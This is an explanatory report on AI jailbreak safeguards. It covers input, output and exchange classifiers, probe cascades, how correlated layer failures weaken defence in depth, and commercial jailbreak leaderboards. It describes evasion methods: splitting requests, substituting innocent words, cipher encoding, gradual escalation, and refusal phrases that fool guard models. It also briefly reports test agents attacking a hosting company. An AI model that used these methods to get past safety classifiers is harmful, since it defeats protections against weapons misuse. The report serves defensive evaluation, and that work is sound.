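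The harmless prompts were unusually hard to classify. They included requests for a history of bomb technology and for a thread on common methods of suicide, which some developers would want to block. Filters should make fewer mistakes on everyday traffic. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports false-positive rates of 0.6% for PromptGuard and 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation service on a different set of prompts, though the filter versions may also differ. A false-positive rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the harmless requests used to measure it.

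The filters also have different weaknesses. GradSafe caught nearly all the Crescendo attempts but none of the CodeChameleon ones, which present the request as encrypted code. LlamaGuard flagged only 39% of the CodeChameleon prompts but 85% of GPT-4o's replies to them, because the replies often weren't disguised. Adding a filter doesn't always help. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a guard model with eight billion parameters cut attack success from 74% to 3%, while five of the six other safeguards made no clear difference.

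### Does evading a filter make an attack weaker?

Xin and colleagues found that attacks that evade filters tend to be less effective, probably because heavily disguising a prompt also confuses the model. Their pass rates include refused attempts, so input detection rates are better evidence of this pattern. On Mistral-7B, LlamaGuard flagged every prompt from the Adaptive attack, which succeeded 99% of the time without filters. It flagged only 43% of prompts from CodeChameleon, but that attack succeeded 42% of the time.

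The trade-off was weaker on GPT-4o. CodeChameleon succeeded 71% of the time on that model, more often than PAIR or TAP, even though LlamaGuard missed most of its prompts at the input. GPT-4o is more capable than Mistral-7B and probably decodes the request more reliably, so disguising a request to evade a filter may reduce an attack's success rate less as models improve.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* measured how much a model's accuracy drops under two attacks that scatter a request over a longer text and disguise the answer. Anthropic's researchers used difficult but harmless science questions, so that refusals wouldn't affect the result. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without the attacks, 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. Both attacks made the model much less accurate, but the gap between them suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy even less.

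### Constitutional Classifiers in 2025

Anthropic's first system of this kind had separate input and output classifiers. Sharma and colleagues wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had a language model generate requests and answers for each kind. They translated and paraphrased these, rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks, and fine-tuned language models on the results to serve as the classifiers. The harmless examples train the classifiers to allow permitted content. For example, the constitution allows explaining school chemistry but not explaining how to purify restricted chemicals.

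In an automated test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks about chemical weapons, 86% succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet without classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. The 86% is high partly because Sharma and colleagues had removed prompts that failed even on a model without safety training. The classifiers increased computing costs by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, but this increase was not statistically significant.

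A test with human-written prompts gives a better idea of what each safeguard added. Sharma and colleagues sampled prompts that people had used to try to break an earlier prototype and replayed them on four systems.

| System | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Model without safety training | 16% |
| Safety-trained model | 14% |
| Safety-trained model with input classifier | 2% |
| Safety-trained model with input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

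Safety training stopped few of the attacks, and the classifiers stopped most of the rest. Even the model without safety training gave a sufficiently detailed answer only 16% of the time, probably because the attackers had changed the questions to get past the classifiers. These results all concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where defining what an answer must not contain is easier than in cybersecurity.

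### Reading the request and answer together

When Anthropic's researchers attacked this system further, they found two weaknesses. Reconstruction attacks split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, for instance across a body of code, and have the model reassemble them. The input classifier receives only the pieces. Output obfuscation has the model replace revealing words with innocent ones, such as calling chemical reagents "food flavourings". An output classifier that doesn't also receive the request can't identify what the words stand for.

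*Constitutional Classifiers++* therefore replaces both classifiers with one exchange classifier, which reads the request first, then rereads it alongside the answer as the model writes. Reconstruction attacks often become visible once the model starts to reassemble the pieces, and a substitution is easier to recognise beside the request that set it up. The existing input classifier also worked as an exchange classifier, so the researchers didn't need new training methods. But a larger model now had to read every answer, so the safeguards used 50% more compute.

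### Cheap checks before costly ones

To reduce that cost, Anthropic's researchers put a cheaper classifier in front. It screens everything and passes suspicious exchanges to the better classifier, which decides whether to block them. False alarms at the first stage cost some computing time but block nobody, so its threshold can be low. If the first check costs *c*₁, the second costs *c*₂, and the first passes on a share *e* of the traffic, the average cost is

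*c*₁ + *e* · *c*₂

In the first version, the first-stage classifier used about a third as much compute as the better, second-stage classifier and passed on about 10% of traffic. The average was therefore 0.33 + 0.10 × 1, or 0.43 of the compute needed to run the better classifier on everything. The first stage accounted for 77% of that, so reducing its compute would save the most. The final version uses a probe as the first stage, which needs almost no compute and passes on 5.5% of traffic. By the same formula, the average falls to about 0.055, an eightfold reduction that matches the one the researchers report. A weakness of both versions is that an attack the first stage misses never reaches the second.

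The probe reads activations from all the model's layers and scores the exchange at every token. In training, the researchers averaged scores over 16 neighbouring tokens, so that one stray high score wouldn't block a harmless answer. They also gave more weight to tokens with high scores, because the training labels apply to whole exchanges and a harmful exchange usually starts harmlessly. A probe trained equally on every token would learn to score harmless openings as harmful. With the new weighting, the probe gets almost no penalty for scoring the opening of a harmful exchange as harmless, but a heavy one for a confident false alarm.

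On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe almost matched a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. A weighted average of their scores did better than either alone, because the two made partly different errors. The researchers chose the weights on the same exchanges they used for testing, which inflates the result, but equal weights did nearly as well. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, which is one reason to run a second check before blocking anyone.

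### Results with human attackers

Anthropic paid outside participants to attack each version, offering up to $35,000. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it obtained answers to more than five of eight target questions and each of those answers was at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The table lists compute relative to the 2025-style system, which the researchers rebuilt for the comparison.

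| System | Relative cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

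The fall in computing overhead is large and clear. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4. The gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are small. If the final system were no more robust than the rebuilt one, we would expect 198,000 attempts to find 3.7 vulnerabilities, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The four systems also protected different Claude models, and the reward rules and half the questions changed partway through.

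Anthropic describes the final system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop, comparing it with the 0.38% increase measured in 2025. Compared with the rebuilt system's 0.073%, the drop is only about a third, and two intermediate versions refused less traffic than the final one. Still, 0.05% is very low. It counts every query flagged in a month of real traffic, including any real attacks, so the false-positive rate can't be much higher.

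### Do fixed attacks overstate a filter's strength?

Most of the attacks in Xin and colleagues' study were not designed to evade filters, and Anthropic's 4.4% comes from a fixed set of prompts. A real attacker can revise an attempt after it fails, so a low success rate on old attacks may be weak evidence about new ones. The best evidence about new attacks comes from people who attacked the systems directly.

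About 183 active participants attacked the 2025 prototype for an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding a universal jailbreak, defined in that test as a single attack that obtains detailed answers to all ten target questions. But the prototype was so strict that it would have refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, so the result is weak evidence of how well a usable system would resist attack. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week attacking a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by classifiers. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four of the 339 participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Successful methods included ciphers, role-play and replacing words that could reveal a harmful request.

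That test was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. Still, after roughly 3,700 hours of combined effort, participants got past the same kind of system that had stopped over 95% of synthetic attacks. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) found a similar gap for prompt injection, in which a web page contains hidden instructions for an AI agent. A guard blocked 94.5% of the original attack pages, but when attackers had 64 attempts to adapt, the guard reduced their success rate only from 93.6% to 84.2%.

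*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that no participant in its bounty programme found an attack on the final system that answered all eight questions, even at half the detail of an unguarded model. Participants also found no attack on the two-stage cascade that answered all eight at full detail, but outside experts later found one, with considerable effort and automated tools. The participants' failure against the final system therefore doesn't show that no such attack exists. Kramár and colleagues are more pessimistic about their own probes, which they say don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

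The objection is therefore largely right about absolute success rates. Fixed attacks can still show which of two classifiers is better at the same false-positive rate, and that a classifier stops attacks the model would have answered. Tests with people also give an estimate of the effort an attack takes. The four universal jailbreaks found for the rebuilt 2025-style system took 27 hours each on average, by the attackers' own account, while the one for the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

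### Faults outside the classifier

A system can also fail to block an answer that its classifier has correctly flagged. During the 2025 bounty programme, one report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues found that the classifier had correctly flagged the answers, but a fault in the surrounding software let through up to 128 tokens after the flag, enough to make the attack look successful. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that such faults also appeared in later development and recommends testing the system end to end. Scoring the classifier on stored exchanges would not have revealed the 2025 fault, because the classifier's decisions were correct.

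## Do training, conversation and classifiers fail together?

Developers combine safeguards, an approach usually called defence in depth, because they expect one to stop what another misses. As OpenAI puts it in *How we think about safety and alignment*, "We stack interventions to create safety through redundancy." In its account of 18 November 2026, OpenAI applies this approach from development to public release. It keeps a model under development in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment), monitors it closely once staff start to use it, and adds protection against misuse when it goes public. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI concluded that sandboxing alone can't contain highly capable models.

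Adding layers of defense only helps if the layers fail on different inputs. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten would fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if they always failed in the same cases. A single technique that fails 1% of the time would then be safer than all ten combined. Dung and Mai also examined seven real alignment techniques and tentatively concluded that many of their failure modes overlap. Their analysis is theoretical and doesn't cover jailbreak classifiers, but the same arithmetic applies to layered defenses against jailbreaks.

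### How correlation changes the joint success rate

Suppose a tester sends the same attack prompts to a model and to an input classifier. If the model answers a share *p*₁ of them and the classifier misses a share *p*₂, the share that gets past both is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) )

where ρ is the correlation between the two failures. It is 0 if they are independent and positive if the classifier tends to miss the prompts that the model answers.

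With *p*₁ = 0.2 and *p*₂ = 0.1, 2% of the attacks would get through if the failures were independent. With ρ = 0.5, the second term adds 0.5 × √(0.16 × 0.09) = 0.06, so 8% get through. The classifier then misses 10% of all prompts but 40% of those that the model would answer. A tester who multiplied the two error rates would underestimate the risk by a factor of four.

With these error rates, ρ can't exceed 0.67. At that maximum, the model answers every prompt that the classifier misses, so 10% get through and the model's training adds no protection beyond the classifier's. Because the maximum depends on the two error rates, correlations are hard to compare across pairs of safeguards that differ a lot in strength.

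### The model's wording can mislead the classifier

Safeguards can fail together because one reads another's output. Safety training makes a model write refusals, which an output classifier then has to interpret. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) examines two datasets that developers use to train safety classifiers, also called guards. All 10,651 refusals of harmful requests in WildGuardMix are labelled "unharmful", and only 114 of the 19,750 refusals in GR-Train are labelled "harmful".

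This imbalance arises because developers often take a dataset's safe answers from safety-trained models, which refuse harmful requests, and its harmful answers from models without safety training. A guard trained on this data may learn to classify an answer with refusal language as safe, even when the answer also contains harmful content.

To test this, Feng and colleagues added stock refusal phrases to harmful answers without changing anything else. As a control, they added sentences that didn't refuse anything. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers for which at least one of three added phrases changed the guard's verdict from harmful to safe.

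| Guard | Refusal phrases | Control sentences |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 37.7 | 0.7 |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 21.7 | 5.0 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 16.0 | 5.7 |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 4.9 | 3.6 |

WildGuard had initially caught only 67% of the harmful answers, so the refusal phrases undid more than half of its detections. WildGuard and the GuardReasoner models were trained on the two imbalanced datasets, while the Nemotron guards were trained on data with a wider range of safe answers, including ones that explain a danger or redirect the conversation. This suggests more varied training data helps, although the guards differ in other ways too.

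Some guards also classify whether the model refused. When a refusal phrase changed WildGuard's verdict on harm, its verdict on refusal changed only 62% of the time. For the larger Qwen3Guard model, the figure was 19%. This suggests the guards aren't simply misclassifying the whole answer as a refusal. Feng and colleagues reduced the errors without retraining by suppressing a small number of internal components. Across seven guards, this lowered the average rate of changed verdicts from 16.4% to 3.4% for phrases at the start of an answer.

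In the three families tested at two sizes, the smaller guard was usually more vulnerable, by six to seven percentage points on average. This matters for two-stage designs that screen everything with a small classifier first.

He and colleagues found that some jailbroken models open with a refusal and then give the harmful answer. Safety training that only partly works could therefore produce text that a guard is likely to misclassify. How often this happens is unknown, because Feng and colleagues inserted the phrases themselves rather than collecting mixed replies from jailbroken models.

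### A conversation can hide an attack from a detector

Earlier turns can make a model more willing to answer, and they can also make an attack harder to detect. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, tested this with GradSafe, one of the filters from the previous section. A gradient shows how a model's weights would have to change to make a given reply more likely. GradSafe pairs the input *x* with an agreeing reply, calculates the gradient *g*(*x*) for selected weights, and compares its direction with the average direction *g*ₕ for known harmful requests:

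score = cos( *g*(*x*), *g*ₕ )

The GradSafe paper tested the method on single prompts. Sheta and colleagues applied it to every run of one or more consecutive user messages in a conversation and kept the highest score. They also scored all the user messages together. The attacks were 537 jailbreak conversations written by people and 149 successful ones generated by Crescendo, which escalates gradually. The harmless conversations were 2,000 real chats from WildChat, chosen to match the human-written attacks in length.

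The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation (0.5 is chance).

| User messages scored together | Human-written attacks, Llama 3.1 8B | Crescendo attacks, Llama 3.1 8B | Human-written attacks, Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| 7 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
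| All | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

On Llama, the detector gets worse as it reads more of the conversation at once. Sheta and colleagues attribute this to dilution, in which harmless messages pull the gradient away from the harmful direction. The effect is clearest in conversations with seven or more user messages, where AUROC falls from 0.86 when the detector scores each message separately to 0.74 when it scores them all together. On Qwen, however, the detector barely works, and it does slightly better reading everything than reading one message, so the decline is a finding about one detector on one model.

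GradSafe did worse than chance on Crescendo, rating the successful attacks as less suspicious than ordinary chats. This is probably because the attacker's messages were polite and neutral, and the harmful content appeared in the model's replies, which GradSafe doesn't read. The same gradual approach that got the model to answer also kept GradSafe's score low. But ρ can't be calculated from these results, because every Crescendo conversation that ran to the end succeeded, leaving no failed ones for comparison.

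The choice of harmless conversations affected the results even more than the number of messages. The three-message version had an AUROC of 0.98 when tested against 183 short, artificial chats on topics such as cooking. The best threshold for those chats flagged 9% of them but 91% of the real harmless conversations.

### Seven safeguards and two attacks

Alotaibi and Ahmed's *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* is the most careful attempt so far to test whether safeguards fail together. The study put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a model with weak safety training, and attacked them with 100 harmful requests.

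One attack used a genetic search to evolve its prompts, much as AutoDAN does. In the other, a language model read each reply and rewrote its prompt. Both attacks could adapt to the safeguard in place, and the researchers ran each three times. For each safeguard, the table shows how often the attacks succeeded and how often Vicuna failed to answer 100 harmless requests on matching topics, both as percentages.

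| Safeguard | How it works | Genetic search | Rewriting model | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74 | 22 | 8 |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text that the model finds improbable | 72 | 24 | 8 |
| Token-anomaly statistic | Blocks unusual strings | 74 | 24 | 8 |
| Early-layer probe | Reads activations | 75 | 21 | 15 |
| Middle-layer probe | Reads activations | 73 | 21 | 26 |
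| Refusal-priming prompt | Encourages refusal through the system prompt | 75 | 7 | 39 |
| Perturbation aggregator | Takes a vote over answers to garbled copies | 65 | 19 | 20 |
| Guard model | Classifies the request and the answer | 3 | 19 | 26 |

Under the genetic search, the guard model provides nearly all the protection. It made little difference under the rewriting attack, which succeeded 19% of the time with the guard and 22% without it. Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest that the genetic search builds prompts from stock sentences that the guard detects as a jailbreak, while the rewriting model makes the request itself look harmless. The comparison may slightly understate the guard's protection, because in their design an attack on a safeguard starts from prompts that had already worked without it.

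The refusal-priming prompt, by contrast, did nothing against the genetic search but cut the success of the rewriting attack by two thirds. A tester who had used only one of the two attacks would have kept a different safeguard depending on which attack it was. The genetic search tried about 30 times as many candidate prompts per request, so its higher success rates elsewhere don't show that it is the better method.

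Two safeguards can "fail together" in three senses. An attacker can get the same harmful requests past both using a different prompt for each, get the same prompt past both, or beat all the system's safeguards working together. Knowing whether one of these is possible doesn't settle whether the others are, because a prompt written to get past one safeguard may fail against the next, much as attacks often fail to transfer between models.

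### Are the same requests vulnerable?

To test whether the same requests get past different safeguards, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the genetic search on each safeguard separately and recorded which requests succeeded. For the 15 pairs of safeguards that don't include the guard model, the correlation was between 0.488 and 0.646. When they ran the same attack repeatedly on the undefended model, the results also correlated across runs, at 0.620 on average, so the correlations between safeguards don't by themselves show a shared weakness.

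Five of the 15 pairs exceeded the average correlation for repeated attacks with no safeguard, by at most 0.026. The three correlations behind that average ranged from 0.564 to 0.658, so a difference of 0.026 means little. No pair of safeguards clearly fails together more than would be expected from repeating the attack without a safeguard. This finding also held when the researchers replaced the automated judge's verdicts with a human annotator's wherever they had them, and no pair then exceeded the average for repeated attacks.

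Safeguards most likely fail together because some requests are easier to get answered than others. Suppose that half of all requests are easy and get past each of two safeguards 90% of the time, while the other half are hard and get past each one 10% of the time. Even if the safeguards fail independently on any given request, both fail on 41% of requests, compared with 25% if their failures were uncorrelated across all requests. The correlation between their failures is 0.64. When Alotaibi and Ahmed controlled for how often each request succeeded on the undefended model, the average correlation fell from 0.585 to 0.171.

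This doesn't mean the safeguards are independent. Correlated failures help an attacker just as much whether they come from a shared flaw or from requests that easily get past safeguards. The cause matters to a developer choosing safeguards, because replacing one mechanism with another won't help much if the same requests still get through easily.

### Do the same prompts get through?

The formula for joint success applies when both safeguards receive the same prompt. To measure joint success, Alotaibi and Ahmed tested every safeguard on the same 800 prompts. They took 100 from each of the seven searches against a safeguard and 100 from the search against the undefended model.

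The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked any prompts, so both passed on the model's own answers. The token-anomaly statistic blocked seven prompts, the middle-layer probe 30 and the guard model 786. Two safeguards can therefore seem to share a blind spot when neither blocks anything, and Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend including the undefended model in every such test.

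This also weakens the earlier comparison between pairs. Four of the seven safeguards left the model almost as exposed to this attack as it was with no safeguard. Attacking two of those four separately was therefore much like attacking the undefended model twice, so a correlation close to 0.620 is unsurprising.

An inactive safeguard may still work well against other attacks. The likelihood filter blocked every prompt that ended in an optimised string of characters, and the middle-layer probe blocked 89% of the harmful requests in undisguised form.

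### What gets past the whole stack?

A developer who tests safeguards separately can also predict the strength of a stack by counting the requests that succeeded against every safeguard in it. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared that prediction with the genetic search's success against the assembled stack. The figures are percentages of requests.

| Stack | Predicted success | Measured success | Success against its best member alone |
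|---|---|---|---|
| All seven safeguards | 1.7 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Six safeguards, without the guard model | 47 | 57 | 65 |
| Likelihood filter and token-anomaly statistic | 65 | 72 | 72 |
| Both probes | 67 | 75 | 73 |
| Middle-layer probe and refusal-priming prompt | 67 | 76 | 73 |
| Token-anomaly statistic and perturbation aggregator | 59 | 66 | 65 |

The predictions were too optimistic for every stack, though the difference for the full six-member stack could easily be due to chance. None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member alone, but the full stack did better than its strongest member by about seven percentage points.

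Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between prediction and measurement to interactions between the safeguards, but much of it may come from the randomness of the attack. Two separate runs against the undefended model, each successful 74% of the time and correlated at 0.620, would both succeed on about 67% of requests. That figure is almost identical to the predictions for the first three pairs in the table, even though no safeguard is involved. An attacker facing the assembled stack needs only one successful run, so counting the requests on which several separate runs all succeeded will make any stack look stronger than it is.

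The evidence that the safeguards interact is much better for harmless requests, where there is no search and the results were identical in all three runs. When each safeguard was tested alone, at least one of them refused 60 of the 100 harmless requests. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that no single safeguard had refused. Alotaibi and Ahmed suspect that the two safeguards that change how the model answers, the refusal-priming prompt and the perturbation aggregator, may together cause refusals that neither causes alone.

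Correlation has the opposite effect on harmless requests. An attack has to get past every layer, but a harmless request fails if any one layer objects. If *f*₁ to *f*₇ are the separate refusal rates, independent errors would lead to a total refusal rate of

1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂) … (1 − *f*₇)

or 81% here. The figure of 60% is lower because the safeguards often object to the same harmless requests. The interactions then cancelled out that benefit.

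### A more strongly trained model

Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the tests on Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses far more requests. With no safeguards in place, the genetic search succeeded on only about 15% of requests. Because there were so few successes, the correlation between repeated runs varied from 0.171 to 0.504, which is too wide a range to serve as a baseline for comparing pairs of safeguards. Controlling for the difficulty of the requests removed 34% of the association, compared with 71% on Vicuna.

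The 800 shared prompts for Llama-2 give the most direct evidence of overlap between training and a detector. The middle-layer probe blocked 514 of them, but Llama-2 would have refused nearly all of these anyway. The probe changed the outcome so rarely that its failures correlated at 0.965 with those of the undefended model. The token-anomaly statistic added more protection even though it blocked fewer prompts (295). It stopped many more that would otherwise have succeeded, and its failures correlated at 0.520 with those of the undefended model.

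The perturbation aggregator reduced the success rate of one set of prompts from 76% to 54% on Vicuna, but on Llama-2 the corresponding prompts succeeded 15% of the time without it and 17% with it. None of the 300 attack attempts on Llama-2 got past the full stack, but the stack also refused every harmless request. Llama-2 had refused half of those requests even without any safeguards.

Both models have seven billion parameters and date from 2023, and all the attacks were single messages. The study therefore can't show how a conversation affects the overlap, or how strongly failures of the safeguards around a current commercial model correlate. That correlation would also be hard to measure, because estimating it requires each safeguard to fail fairly often, and the guard model failed too rarely even in this study.

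### Combining filters against fixed attacks

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* found more encouraging results for layered defences. It tested 15 defences, alone and in combination, against five attacks chosen from an initial 19. The table shows by what percentage each combination reduced attack success, averaged over the five attacks on Vicuna and GPT-3.5. The column for independent failures multiplies the share of attacks that one part fails to stop by the share that the other fails to stop. The comparison is only rough because the figures are averages over different attacks.

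| Combination | Each part alone | If failures were independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard and WildGuard on the output | 67 and 71 | 90 | 84 |
| PromptGuard and WildGuard on the input | 54 and 80 | 91 | 87 |
| Two input guards with two output guards | 82 and 84 | 97 | 95 |

In each case the combination let fewer attacks through than either part alone, but about 1.4 to 1.9 times as many as if the parts had failed independently. Combining guards increased protection faster than it reduced the quality of ordinary answers. The input pair lowered a score for that quality by 7.0%, the output pair by 7.4%, and all four guards together by only 7.8%. Combining guards reduces quality less when they make the same mistakes on harmless requests.

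Some of the defences interacted. Two methods that add safety text to the prompt reduced attack success by 30.5% when applied in one order and by 21.9% in the other. The paper chose the best options at each stage before combining stages, and acknowledges that this could miss a better combination of individually weaker defences.

A larger combination of five guards and one change to the prompt also worked on newer models. It stopped all the attacks on GPT-5.4-mini and reduced their success on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite by 96%, but it rejected about 8% of 250 harmless requests written to sound borderline.

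These results are better than Alotaibi and Ahmed's largely because the attacker was weaker. *CASCADE* selected attacks that worked well on undefended models and didn't adapt them to the guards. Its figures therefore show how well layers stop known attacks.

### Rules and model judges for AI agents

If safeguards fail together because they work in similar ways, combining different kinds should help. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested this on gates that approve or block an AI agent's actions, such as deleting a database, before the agent carries them out. One gate was a set of 174 text patterns, and four others were language models that judged each action. The test included 1,119 actions, 560 of which a gate should block.

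The patterns missed 13.4% of these and one of the judges missed 10.5%. If their errors were independent, both would have missed 1.4%, close to the actual 1.3%. Two judges that each missed 10.5% would both have missed 1.1% if their errors were independent, but they both missed 5.2%. That corresponds to a ρ of about 0.43 in the formula for joint success.

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

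*n* = ln *P* / ln *g*

where *P* is the share of dangerous actions that every gate misses and *g* is the geometric mean of the gates' separate miss rates. Two independent gates give *n* = 2. If escalating an action to a human counts as a miss, any two judges were worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, while the patterns and one judge were worth 1.9 to 2.1. Adding a judge from another developer hardly helped.

A gate's accuracy on its own did not reliably show how much it would add to other gates. The pattern gate and an average judge had similar miss rates, 13.9% and 13.3%. Yang added the pattern gate, and separately a fourth judge, to every possible set of three judges. In total, the pattern gate caught 86 of the actions that those sets had missed, and the fourth judge caught 22. When escalations counted as catches, the gap was smaller, at 31 to 21. Extra patterns for cloud services reduced the pattern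 gate's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but they caught nothing more when combined with the judges, which were already catching the same actions.

These results don't prove that rules and judges fail independently. Yang planned a statistical test of that claim before collecting most of the judges' answers, and the data were too uncertain to pass it. The default patterns missed 53% of the actions in a set they weren't designed for. The study also didn't include an adaptive attacker, and someone who knows the patterns can write an action that matches none of them.

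Alotaibi and Ahmed's token-anomaly statistic also shows that a different kind of safeguard helps only if it can detect the attacks it faces. It was their only safeguard that didn't use a language model, but it added nothing on Vicuna because it almost never blocked an attack.

### When another layer helps

A new layer helps if it stops some of the attacks that get past the existing ones. In the example with *p*₁ = 0.2 and *p*₂ = 0.1, adding the classifier to the model reduces the share of successful attacks by

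*p*₁ × (1 − share of those attacks that the classifier misses)

With ρ = 0.5, the classifier's benefit is 0.2 × 0.6, or 12 percentage points, compared with 18 if the failures were independent. Correlation can't remove the benefit entirely here, because the classifier misses fewer attacks than the model answers and so must stop some that the model would answer. A layer that missed at least as many attacks as the model answers would add nothing at the maximum correlation.

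Whether the classifier is worth adding depends on how many harmless requests it blocks. In the previous section's example, 100 of a million requests are harmful, and the classifier blocks about 5,000 harmless ones at a false-positive rate of 0.5%. If the model and classifier fail independently, the classifier stops 18 attacks that the model would have answered, and blocks about 278 harmless requests for each. With ρ = 0.5, it stops 12 and blocks about 417 for each. A provider might accept that many blocked requests to prevent help with biological weapons, but not to prevent mild insults.

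The estimate also has to come from attacks developed against the complete system, because testing layers separately misses how they interfere with one another. On Vicuna, adding the other six safeguards to the guard model made no clear difference to how often the genetic search succeeded, but raised the refusal rate for harmless requests from 26% to 83%.

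## What have tests of deployed systems found?

Researchers can add and remove safeguards around a small open model, but they usually have to attack a commercial system as a whole. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation in Berkeley, tested the flagship models of four companies this way. It sent the same attacks to each model through its developer's API, leaving in place whatever classifiers the developer runs there (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*).

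### How FAR.AI searched for universal jailbreaks

The researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 can carry a harmful request on their own, for instance by embedding it in a fictional document. Another 21 add something to the attack, such as a persona or invented examples of compliance. Seventeen encode or otherwise transform the request, and six are fixed follow-up messages. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. FAR.AI tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 put together by an experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to find their weaknesses).

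The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Half of them stated a harmful purpose, and half asked for technical details with little legitimate use. Each combination was first tested on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least half, it was tested on 24 others, and if it passed again, on the full set of 72. FAR.AI called a combination a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of that set in any one domain.

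| System | Universal jailbreaks, random search | Universal jailbreaks, expert-guided | Total | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6% of the random ones. Both kinds of attack did best in the same domains, so the expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses as the random combinations, but more efficiently.

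The average cost is the money spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch announcement, gives an even lower figure of $24 for cyber requests to Grok. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of finding and confirming the first:

cost ≈ price per attempt × combinations tried × attempts per combination

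FAR.AI assumed that the attacker tries each combination on eight requests, confirms the promising ones on about 100, and gains little from near-duplicates. On this estimate, finding a first universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 on Grok and $307 to $581 on Gemini, depending on the domain. This estimate ranks the models in the same order as the average cost does, but it ranks the domains differently. Cyber is Grok's cheapest domain by average cost, but on this estimate it is the most expensive of the four in which FAR.AI found any universal jailbreaks.

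### Why finding none isn't proof of robustness

If a share *p* of all combinations were universal jailbreaks, the chance that 1,000 random ones would all fail is

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰

This stays above 5% as long as *p* is below about 0.3%. Among 100 million combinations, 0.3% would be 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The expert's 500 failed combinations make that many unlikely, but they don't rule out a smaller number. FAR.AI's $14,000 figure is based on the same kind of bound. The figure applies to someone who searches this collection of techniques at random, and a better method might cost less.

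The automated judge also missed 23.6% of the responses that human reviewers counted as jailbreaks. If it missed the same share for every attack, an attack would need a true success rate of about 98% to score 75%. In biology, where the judge missed 33%, even a perfect attack would score only 67%. The misses must have been uneven, because FAR.AI recorded ten biological universal jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3, but the counts are probably still too low. The ranking is more reliable, since the judge missed similar shares on Gemini and Grok, and reviewers found no jailbreaks among 200 responses from earlier Claude and GPT models.

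More importantly, FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, which can produce very different results for the same model. In *aiXamine* (2026), Gemini 3 scored about 95 out of 100 for robustness against two sets of fixed attacks but only 20 against PAIR, an adaptive attack. The security company Gray Swan similarly found in December 2026 that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

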